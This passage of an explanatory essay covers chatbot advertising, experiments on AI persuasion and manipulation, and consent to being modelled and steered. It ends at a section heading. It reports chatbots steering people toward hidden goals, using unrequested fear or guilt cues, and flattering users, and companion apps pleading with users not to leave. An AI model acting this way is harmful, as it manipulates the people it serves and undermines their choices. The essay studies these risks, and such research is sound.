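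Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that language models could create a market in people's intentions. Social media companies sell access to people's attention. In an *intention economy*, companies would use conversation to find out, predict and influence what people plan to do, such as seeing a film or voting for a candidate, and would sell that ability to others.

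The argument was partly a forecast, because much of its evidence came from companies' public statements and research projects, which show what companies hoped to do rather than what they were selling. The trade in intentions is also older than chatbots, since search engines have long sold advertisements beside searches such as "cheap flights to Rome". The writer Doc Searls had already used the phrase "intention economy" for a more hopeful idea, a market in which customers tell sellers what they want on their own terms. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can ask about a person's plan and discuss it while they are still making it.

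Advertising has since come to several major chatbots. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, compared their policies in early December 2026:

| Service | Advertisements | What can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | The current chat and rough location; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and reactions to earlier ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; with personalisation on, also past chats, memories and other Microsoft data |
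| Google's AI answers in Search | Inside some answers, in English, in 12 countries | The search; with personalisation on, also the user's Google ad profile |
| Meta AI | None in the chat, but chats influence ads on Facebook and Instagram | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics that Meta treats as sensitive |
| Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity | None | Not applicable |

ChatGPT is the clearest example of an advertising loop. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and was offering them in 89 countries by October, when more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The system chooses advertisements by their "expected relevance and outcomes", using signals that include the "context and intent" of the conversation, according to the company's guide for advertisers. Osmundson (2026), in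 *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets this intent across several messages.

Advertisers can pay per click and can have the system optimise for results such as purchases. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that these two kinds together made up most campaigns by the end of August. The system therefore observes a conversation, estimates what the user intends, shows an advertisement and learns whether it worked.

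Several safeguards separate ChatGPT's advertising from the opportunistic assistant. In its *Ads in ChatGPT* guide for users, OpenAI promises that advertisements are labelled and don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't see people's chats. It shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as children's, or near topics such as personal health, mental health or politics. It also states that it doesn't "optimize for time spent". If OpenAI keeps these promises, an advertiser can't make ChatGPT argue for its product in an ordinary answer. Zoltan cautions that nobody outside the company can verify that advertisements don't influence the answers.

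However, these exclusions are based on topics, and a user's state can matter whatever the topic. An exhausted student who asks about headphones isn't discussing their health, so the topic rule would not stop an advertisement. OpenAI's guides do not describe estimating fatigue or confusion, and there is no good evidence that its advertising system does so. But a system that learns which conversations lead to purchases could unintentionally come to favour those that show signs of fatigue, as in the invented detector example. To guard against this, a company could test whether its advertisements work better on tired or confused users, and correct the system if they do.

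OpenAI is also testing conversational advertisements. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) introduces "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. These agents are closer to Rosenberg's loop than static advertisements are, because they can respond to a customer's objections. A customer who has chosen to talk to a seller is at least in a better position than the man in the coffeehouse, who doesn't know anyone is selling to him.

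Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, what people typed or said to its AI would influence the posts and advertisements they saw outside those conversations. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other topics to choose advertisements. Zoltan reports that the practice doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and that users elsewhere have no setting to turn it off.

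Information can also flow in the other direction, from people's browsing to the assistant. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that Meta planned to personalise its AI's replies with data about people's activity on other companies' sites and apps. Something a person looked at in an online shop could then affect what the assistant tells them, and their response could affect which advertisements they see next. Neither use of the data shows that Meta estimates users' cognitive states, but together they connect parts of a feedback loop that used to be in separate products.

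Chatbots without advertisements can also have feedback loops, because a company funded by subscriptions profits when users stay. Subscriptions remove the outside sponsor, and a subscriber who gets bad advice may eventually leave. But a student whom the chatbot flatters may renew the subscription before an exam reveals that the advice was bad.

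## How far AI systems have been shown to steer people

A company gains from a feedback loop only if the system's messages change what people believe or do. Researchers have begun to measure these changes in experiments with people. In most, a chatbot argues for one side of a question. In some, it also has information about the person, and in one set it tries to keep people talking after they say goodbye.

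### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, using the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal such as reforming India's farm subsidies. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

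- **Told to manipulate:** the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Hidden goal only:** the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants didn't talk to the model. They turned over information cards, which also favoured one side.

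People who initially opposed the promoted side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already leaned toward the promoted side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then had a chance to act. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a cash bonus to make a donation, invest it or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards. The published counts give these percentages:

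| | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
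| Finance: invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. If a share *p* of one group does something and a share *q* of another group does it, the odds ratio is:

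[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The odds ratio for changing sides, comparing the model told to manipulate with the cards, was 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. Odds ratios can sound larger than the changes they describe. The highest in the study, 4.76, was for strengthened views in finance, where the share of people whose views strengthened slightly less than tripled, from 17% to 49%.

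The model changed opinions more than actions. It had no significant effect on donations in the policy experiments, on requests for an adviser in finance, or on either action in health. The clearest effect involving money was on investing the bonus, but that result is hard to interpret because participants invested in whatever mix of funds they had settled on, so it also counted people who rejected the model's advice and then invested. The conversation may have made people more confident in their own choice without persuading them to follow the model's advice.

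The cards used for comparison were also one-sided, so the study measures what a persuasive chatbot adds to one-sided reading. No participants talked to an even-handed chatbot, so some of the effect may have come from being able to ask questions. In finance especially, the conversation may have helped people understand the funds. Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation.

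On health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did. The health cards, which looked like reviews by focus group members, were more persuasive than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

People's responses also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only five of twelve. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their views. However, these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, and the study doesn't give the model's effect in each country. The differences therefore don't show that the model had more influence in India, where participants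 may have been readier to sign petitions whatever they had read.

Few participants seem to have suspected the hidden goal. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. When the model had only a hidden goal, the average was 3.6 in policy and 3.8 in finance, both closer to agreement than disagreement.

### Steering people to the wrong answer

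None of the choices DeepMind offered had a wrong answer, since a cautious person can sensibly prefer the steady fund and a bold one the risky fund. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) instead offered two index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less effectively.

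This is stronger evidence of potential harm than DeepMind's, because nobody had a good reason to prefer the worse fund. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest.

Talking to a chatbot does not always change what people do with their money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who had earned a place in a lottery for £97 decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Neither AI nor human advice changed their decisions. But the model was instructed only to discuss the donation and stay on topic, with no side to argue for. The study therefore did not test a chatbot with a goal, which is the case that matters for advertising. The average could also have stayed the same because advice led some people to give more and others to give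 less.

### Manipulative cues and success

DeepMind's researchers also counted how often the model's replies contained any of eight cues of manipulation: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, blaming or maligning an outside group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. Another language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for these cues.

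At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The 8.8% is worrying because nobody had asked for those cues. But more than tripling the rate barely affected the results. On policy, 49% of people changed sides when the model was instructed to manipulate and 46% when it had only a hidden goal, a difference that could easily be chance.

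Participants were less likely to end a conversation agreeing with the model if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting.

Extra cues probably made so little difference partly because both versions of the model also gave arguments and information, which may have accounted for most of the persuasion. The count of cues is also imprecise, since the model that counted them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

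The instruction to manipulate did help in some cases. In finance it strengthened more people's views, and in health it raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But the cues may not have caused even these effects. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations, and participants found the model told to manipulate more knowledgeable and less repetitive, so it may have succeeded on health because it was better to talk to.

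A company can't show that its assistant is harmless by showing that the assistant seldom uses manipulative language. Evidence that an attempt to manipulate users failed wouldn't excuse the attempt either.

Companies' models also differ in how readily they try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, while recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics such as radicalisation. DeepMind's rates of manipulative cues may therefore not apply to other companies' models.

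### What knowing the user adds

If knowing about a person helps to persuade them, a system that models its users should be more persuasive than one that doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether such knowledge helps. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had only small effects, and that the amount of factual information in the model's replies mattered much more.

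Matz and colleagues showed people short messages, such as a phone advertisement written to appeal to extraverts, and asked for their reactions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss political issues with a chatbot and measured whether their opinions changed. An advertisement can appeal to someone's taste without changing their mind, so favourable reactions are easier to produce than new opinions.

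Knowing a user's profile may also help less in a conversation than in an advertisement. Someone who writes a short advertisement learns nothing from the reader, so even a single fact about the reader's personality is useful. In a conversation, people explain what they think and why they disagree, and any chatbot can respond to that. The "unpersonalised" chatbot therefore also adapts to the person, so an experiment that compares it with a personalised one measures only the value of knowing more in advance.

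Other work supports both sides. Lin and colleagues (2025), also cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 debated people online, as evidence that information about a person makes a chatbot more persuasive.

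Giving people relevant facts is the core of rational persuasion, so it would be reassuring if AI systems persuaded people mainly this way, as long as the facts were true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive in Hackenburg's study sometimes also made them less accurate. A chatbot that makes many plausible claims may persuade people because they can't check every claim.

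The UK government's AI Security Institute tested personalised AI advice on decisions in people's own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. For a random half of these people, the model was given their demographic details and their answers to questionnaires, including questions about the problem itself. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of this half reported having followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others.

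The effect is real but small, at about four percentage points, and it may come from better advice. For example, a model with information that someone works night shifts can avoid suggesting a morning run. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in commercial chatbots, which may retain information from hundreds of conversations.

### Three-quarters followed the advice

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the same trial as showing that up to 79% of 6,474 participants followed a chatbot's advice. Those numbers apparently come from a later, larger version. In the 2025 version, the figure was about 75%.

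The advice was mostly ordinary help with everyday problems. The researchers trained a small model to detect harmful advice and block it before participants saw it. They found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 people would have seen at least one such message. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

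In a comparison group that talked to the chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% of participants also reported following its advice. Many suggestions are easy to follow, and some people would have done the same thing anyway, so the 75% figure does not show that GPT-4o changed what three-quarters of people did. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Participants had also asked for help, so following the advice is not evidence of manipulation.

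Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

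In the trial, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them or sought their approval. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not vary the flattery themselves, so flattery may not be the cause. If it is, a company that rewards flattery because users like it would also make its assistant's advice more influential, whether the advice is good or bad.

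### Appeals to stay after a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people use them longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* measured how often users say goodbye before leaving. Across three sources, they did so in 12% to 23% of conversations. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Many told the user they were leaving too soon. Others suggested that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes well-being and produced no such replies.

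Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let people leave without appealing to them to stay. But the audit doesn't show that the other companies planned the appeals. A language model playing a devoted partner may produce clingy replies because such characters are common in fiction, and a company may keep those replies because they hold users' attention.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. After the other four manipulative replies, the averages ranged from 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

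The hint of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, and anger also led people to write more. Those who stayed did not enjoy themselves more. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just grabbed their arm in its story. The appeals therefore delayed people without changing their minds about leaving, which is close to most definitions of manipulation.

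The effect may be smaller in daily life than in the experiment. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they had no need to leave and no reason to resist an intriguing question. The extra conversation also lasted less than a minute and a half. In a further experiment, such tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measures only the length of conversations may be losing customers without noticing.

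*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long study, suggests that people can also remain attached to a chatbot as their enjoyment of it fades. It compared chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user with chatbots adjusted to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit faded as the conversations continued. People remained attached, yet their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of the other group, so frequent use is poor evidence that a companion is good for someone.

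### The missing experiment on passing states

These experiments show that chatbots can influence people, but not that inferring a cognitive state makes the influence stronger. The personalisation studies used lasting traits or facts collected in advance. In the goodbye experiment, the chatbot responded to an intention people had stated outright, and everyone in a group received the same reply. None of these experiments varied a persuasive message according to whether the person seemed tired, confused or unsure. The physics tutor ITSPOKE and the survey assistant built by Liu and colleagues did adapt to such states, but they were designed to help people learn or answer correctly.

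The opportunistic study assistant, which waits until a student is tired before making its offer, is still a plausible danger, though we don't know how large the danger is. This gap doesn't show that exploiting people's states would fail.

An experiment could test whether offers work better when they are timed to a person's detected state. A chatbot would make the same offer to everyone, with people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group would get the offer at a random moment, and the second when a detector flagged the person as tired. The third would get it when a different participant had been flagged, so the offers would come at similar times but would not be matched to the person's own state. If offers worked better in the second group than in the third, the advantage would come from detecting that person's state and not just from making offers later in the session. A separate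 experiment could hold the timing constant and vary the wording.

The researchers would also need to know how good the detector was. In the invented example of tired students, using the detector raised the acceptance rate by about 5 percentage points, a third of the true difference between tired and rested students, because more than half of its flags were wrong. A weak result might mean that the detector was poor, not that tired people resist persuasion well. To find out, the researchers could ask a random sample of participants how tired they felt, or make some people tired with a long task before the offer.

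Small effects also require large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly this many people:

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If knowing a person's state added as much as knowing their personal details did in the UK trial (a rise from 73.6% to 77.7%), a study would need about 1,700 people in each group to detect this. Its three groups would total over 5,000 people, far more than took part in any of the studies that inferred states from typing and mouse movements.

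Participants' actions would be more informative than their stated intentions. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several days, asks people whether they would act on that day's advice, but someone may sincerely say yes and then do nothing. A better measure would be a small purchase with real money that people could cancel the next day. If offers made when the system detected fatigue led to more purchases and also to more cancellations after a night's sleep, that would be good evidence that they worked by exploiting a temporary weakness. If people kept what they bought, the system might only have found a convenient moment to ask.

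## What consent to being modelled and steered would require

Even weak influence needs a justification, and companies usually point to the user's consent. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of a patient who chooses a risky experimental operation and signs the form. The surgeon seems to do nothing wrong by operating. Without the patient's agreement, the same cut would be an assault. A student who taps "I agree" before using the study assistant has also given permission, but it is much less clear what the student has agreed to.

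### The usual conditions

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that consent in medical ethics requires patients to be capable of deciding, to have adequate information and to choose voluntarily. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires consent to be specific and lets people withdraw it at any time. Inferring users' cognitive states from their behaviour makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

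*Information* is a problem because, when a student begins using the assistant, nobody can list everything it will infer. Its inferences will depend on what the student goes on to say and how later software interprets it. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls. The customers could hardly have known what these purchases would reveal. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) describes the resulting gap in privacy law, where companies ask for consent to collect data but this consent doesn't cover what AI later infers from it.

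Behavior Latticing makes consent harder because Zhao and colleagues want it to reach conclusions that users may not have reached about themselves, and people can't consider in advance whether to reveal something they don't know. A company can still name the kinds of state it will estimate. A student would learn far more from "We estimate how sure you are of each answer, and never your mood" than from "we use your data to personalise your experience".

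*Understanding* takes more than information, because a student may read that the assistant analyses "vocal features" without realising that it treats a rising pitch on the word "gravity" as a sign of doubt. An example from the student's own speech would explain this better than a longer policy. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach, using a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, their comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences they found intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Explaining beforehand what a system can infer might therefore reduce discomfort, though a correlation between ratings can't prove it.

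How people feel about being modelled also depends on the inferences made, which they can't see when they consent. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants were comfortable 66% of the time with accurate inferences about themselves, but only 27% of the time with extremely inaccurate ones.

Consent is no longer *specific* when the purpose changes. A student who agreed in September to let the assistant estimate their confidence for teaching has not agreed to let the company use those estimates for advertising in January.

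*Withdrawal* is simple for a stored profile, because the company can delete it. If the company has also trained its model on the student's reactions, deleting the records doesn't remove their effect on the model. Pistilli and Trevelin note that retraining is expensive and that methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data are hard to use at scale. A student who withdraws in May also can't easily undo the habits and beliefs that the assistant has encouraged all year.

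### Four permissions instead of one

A single "I agree" button combines four things that the student may want to treat differently:

- **Collection:** the assistant records the student's voice to transcribe the answers.
- **Inference:** it estimates from the recording how sure the student is.
- **Adaptation:** it changes how it gives the help the student asked for, for example by explaining more slowly.
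- **Influence:** it uses the estimate to move the student towards a particular choice, such as buying the paid version.

There is no sharp line between adapting to a student and influencing them, since explaining free fall more slowly also affects what they believe. But the student came to learn physics and did not ask for a sales pitch.

Users distinguish between inferences according to who uses them and for what purpose. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, comfort averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target advertisements, and 2.34 if other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The participants were few and unusually familiar with AI, and the inferences mostly concerned lasting matters such as interests and relationships, so the averages may not apply to the public or to temporary states. The differences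 between the averages are more reliable because the same people judged the same inferences.

The GDPR also favours separate requests. Under Recital 43, reproduced by the DPO Centre, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't consent separately to different kinds of data processing where that would be appropriate. The same applies if a company makes a service depend on consent that the service doesn't need. For example, a physics tutor needs the student's answers to teach, but it doesn't need permission to time advertisements.

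### How often to ask

An assistant that estimates five states and uses each for three purposes would have to make fifteen requests if it sought separate permission for each combination. A student would probably agree to all fifteen without reading them.

*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) examined this trade-off for voice assistants. Amazon's Alexa can ask aloud for permission to share a user's data and accept "I approve" as the answer. Eight experts in privacy, technology and regulation rated 41 statements about what spoken consent should involve, scoring each for its relevance, how easily developers could act on it and how usable it would be for the public. They then read one another's anonymous comments on the most disputed statements and could change their ratings.

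The experts strongly supported seven statements, including that users should give clear consent, be told how to withdraw it, and be able to withdraw it by voice. They were much less supportive of asking users to renew their consent regularly. One predicted that customers would tire of the question and stop paying attention, and another thought that asking once should be enough. They preferred to let users set general rules in advance, though one objected that consent must be linked to a purpose and so can't be a blanket permission. The study collected expert opinions and did not test how users would respond to any of these designs.

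Speech also puts people under time pressure. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research criticising Alexa for giving users eight seconds to respond, which is very little time to decide who should know how confident they are.

A reasonable compromise is for the study assistant to ask once whether it may estimate the student's confidence to help teach them, and to ask again only if the company wants to infer a new state, use it for a new purpose or share it with someone new. Each permission should be narrow, but a student can refuse broadly, for example by ruling out any use of their mood to sell them things, because a refusal doesn't give anyone access to their data. The student should also be able to stop the confidence estimates and keep using the assistant. If the company would make the estimates whatever the student answered, it shouldn't ask, because asking would mislead the student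 into thinking they had a choice.

### When the state itself weakens consent

A heavily sedated patient can't validly consent to an operation, and an exhausted or confused student may have a milder form of the same problem. Inferring users' states makes the problem worse because the company can choose to ask for consent when they are tired or confused. An assistant that detects exhaustion could wait until the end of a three-hour session to request wider permissions.

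The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) treat consent as invalid if inappropriate pressure or influence prevented the person from exercising their free will (quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2020). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that manipulation undermines consent. If a company manipulates users into consenting to be steered, that consent therefore can't justify the steering.

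It is simpler to ask for consent at a fixed point, such as before the first lesson, than to check first whether the student is tired, because that check would itself need permission. If the student says yes later, at the end of a long session, the assistant could wait for confirmation the next day, while a no would take effect at once. A mistaken no leaves the student without a feature overnight, but after a mistaken yes the company may already have shared its estimate of the student's cognitive state.

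Some people have lasting difficulty giving consent. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 older people with cognitive impairment used AI health tools and chatbots. They interviewed 31 directly, and a doctor or family member on behalf of each of the other 14. Several tools gave caregivers some control. When one man tried to change the time of a reminder, the software required a second person's face recognition. One woman's son had chosen some of her settings.

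Doctors liked such arrangements partly because they made a human accountable. People with mild impairment often resented them. One man's software told him to consult his family about things he felt able to decide. He said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Meng and colleagues connect such complaints with the *dignity of risk*, the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should still be able to make choices and take reasonable risks.

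Complaints almost disappeared among people with severe impairment, but this is poor evidence that they accepted the arrangement, because caregivers spoke for all 11 of them. One caregiver said a woman "just does whatever she's told". A man with moderate impairment, who could speak for himself, said that such limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. Some people had evidently adjusted their expectations, while others may have lost the ability to object.

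These interviews can't show how common such conflicts are, but they suggest that shared control should depend on the decision as well as the diagnosis. A man who can set his own reminder may still want his daughter's help before changing a medicine, and he could choose her as his helper while his impairment is mild. Meng and colleagues also suggest that software could adjust its level of protection when it detects slow responses or signs of frustration. But the software would then be inferring users' states too, and these users may find it especially hard to consent to that.

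### Employees and students

A person can understand a request and still be unable to refuse it. WP29, the group of EU privacy regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, concluded that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Suppose a call centre wants to use software to estimate its workers' fatigue. A worker may fear that refusing will suggest she has something to hide, and the more of her colleagues agree, the more her refusal will stand out.

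Employers may rely on workers' consent in limited situations, according to the law firm Birketts' article *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*. An optional fatigue alert that only the worker can see might be one such situation. Smedley (2025), writing for UNESCO's UK commission, reports that UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology warns against tools that monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent. But employees can give explicit consent because they are afraid to refuse.

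Students are in a similar position. The school picks the software, the teacher who sees the estimates may also give the marks, and a child may take a request from the school as an instruction. If the choice were fair, students who refused would get the same lessons, and the teacher would not be told who they were. This is hard to arrange for group work, where one microphone records everyone. If a school can't offer a real alternative, it should defend the software on its educational merits and not rely on a signed consent form.

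### Asking for the steering

Consent to being steered is most convincing when the user asks for the steering. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called INA for people who want help staying on task, described in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*. The user types an intention, such as "study", and INA asks up to two questions to make it more precise. Every two seconds, a language model compares a screenshot with the intention and scores the mismatch from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, INA politely asks whether the user would like to return to the task. It repeats such messages every 30 seconds until they do, then praises them. The intention can also be to rest, in which case INA counts opening a work document as a distraction.

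Twenty-two students and job-seekers used three programs for a week each, in random order. One was INA, another gave simple reminders of their stated intention every 25 minutes, and the third only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with INA and 16.6% with the simple reminders, a difference of almost four minutes an hour. They reported concentrating better with INA but found it more disruptive.

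The figures for time off task may overstate INA's effect, because the method that triggers its messages also measured the outcome. Users may partly have learned to avoid whatever INA flags. Their own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions rose only from 4.23 to 4.44 out of 5.

Some participants were uncomfortable even though they had agreed to take part. Two said the recording made them feel monitored. One of them turned the program off for work involving payments, and another participant was uneasy when INA detected them chatting with other people. Screenshots of a chat also capture messages from people who haven't consented.

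A user's request doesn't justify every goal, either. In a demonstration, Choi and colleagues gave INA the intention of hacking into a hospital server. INA praised activity that served this goal and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction. Only the user had asked for this steering, although the hack could harm the hospital's patients.

INA's users can ignore its messages or stop the session at any time, so it never holds them to an earlier decision. Some people want to be held to one. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. A student might ask the assistant to block social media until midnight, whatever they say later, and then demand access at ten.

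The student made the earlier decision with a clear head, which is a reason to favour it. Kovacs and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, also found that people who use such tools weaken their own rules over time while expecting to tighten them again soon. But by ten o'clock the student may have learned something new, for instance that a friend is in trouble. Odysseus knew exactly what danger was coming, and his crew untied him once it had passed. An advance commitment deserves more respect if it is similarly narrow and short, serves the person's own goal and allows for emergencies. A ten-minute delay before unlocking would guard against an impulse without overruling a considered change of mind.

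The student can also withdraw consent to the inference without cancelling the commitment. If they tell the assistant to stop monitoring their screen, it can stop at once and leave the website block in place, because the block doesn't depend on monitoring.

### Limits that consent can't waive

Pistilli and Trevelin describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person freely agrees to share data and so enables systems that later narrow their choices. Steering can create a similar trap. An assistant may lead a student to want what it recommends, and the student may then renew their consent partly for that reason. This supports the view that some uses should be off limits even if the user consents. A May 2025 draft of UNESCO's Recommendation, quoted in The Sociable, took this position, stating that neurotechnology should "never be used to exert undue influence or manipulation".

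Critics can reply that such limits are paternalistic, because adults who may choose risky surgery should also be free to choose a cheaper tutor that shows them advertisements when they are tired. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had decided that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy, and said, "I acknowledge that I made that choice."

Some philosophical accounts of manipulation strengthen this reply. According to the abstract on Soziopolis, Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* explains the wrong in terms of people's rights against interference. People can usually waive such rights, as boxers do when they let an opponent hit them. If Gibert is right, consent might make some manipulation acceptable.

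The charge of paternalism is convincing against a ban on INA or on a strict study lock, because the users of these tools choose the goal and can judge the results. It is weaker against a ban on exploiting fatigue, which would leave people free to shop when they are tired and would only stop a company from using an estimate of their tiredness to sell to them. The cheaper tutor might disappear under such a ban, but customers could hardly judge in advance whether the discount was worth it, because they can't predict what they will buy when they are most tired.

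One person's consent can also pressure others. If well-rested employees agree to fatigue monitoring because it makes them look good, their employer can draw conclusions about everyone who refuses. A limit that nobody can waive protects people who would otherwise suffer for refusing. Minimum wages work similarly, because workers who could agree to less would soon be pressured to do so.

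## Whether transparency, user control and warnings work

A student who has agreed to let a study assistant estimate their confidence for teaching still needs a way to see the estimate, and to resist if the assistant starts using it to sell them things. Researchers have tried showing users their profile and letting them change it, labelling sponsored suggestions, and warning people mid-conversation. Some of these measures made people more aware of the system's influence and one made them follow it less, but none has clearly done both.

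### Seeing and changing the profile

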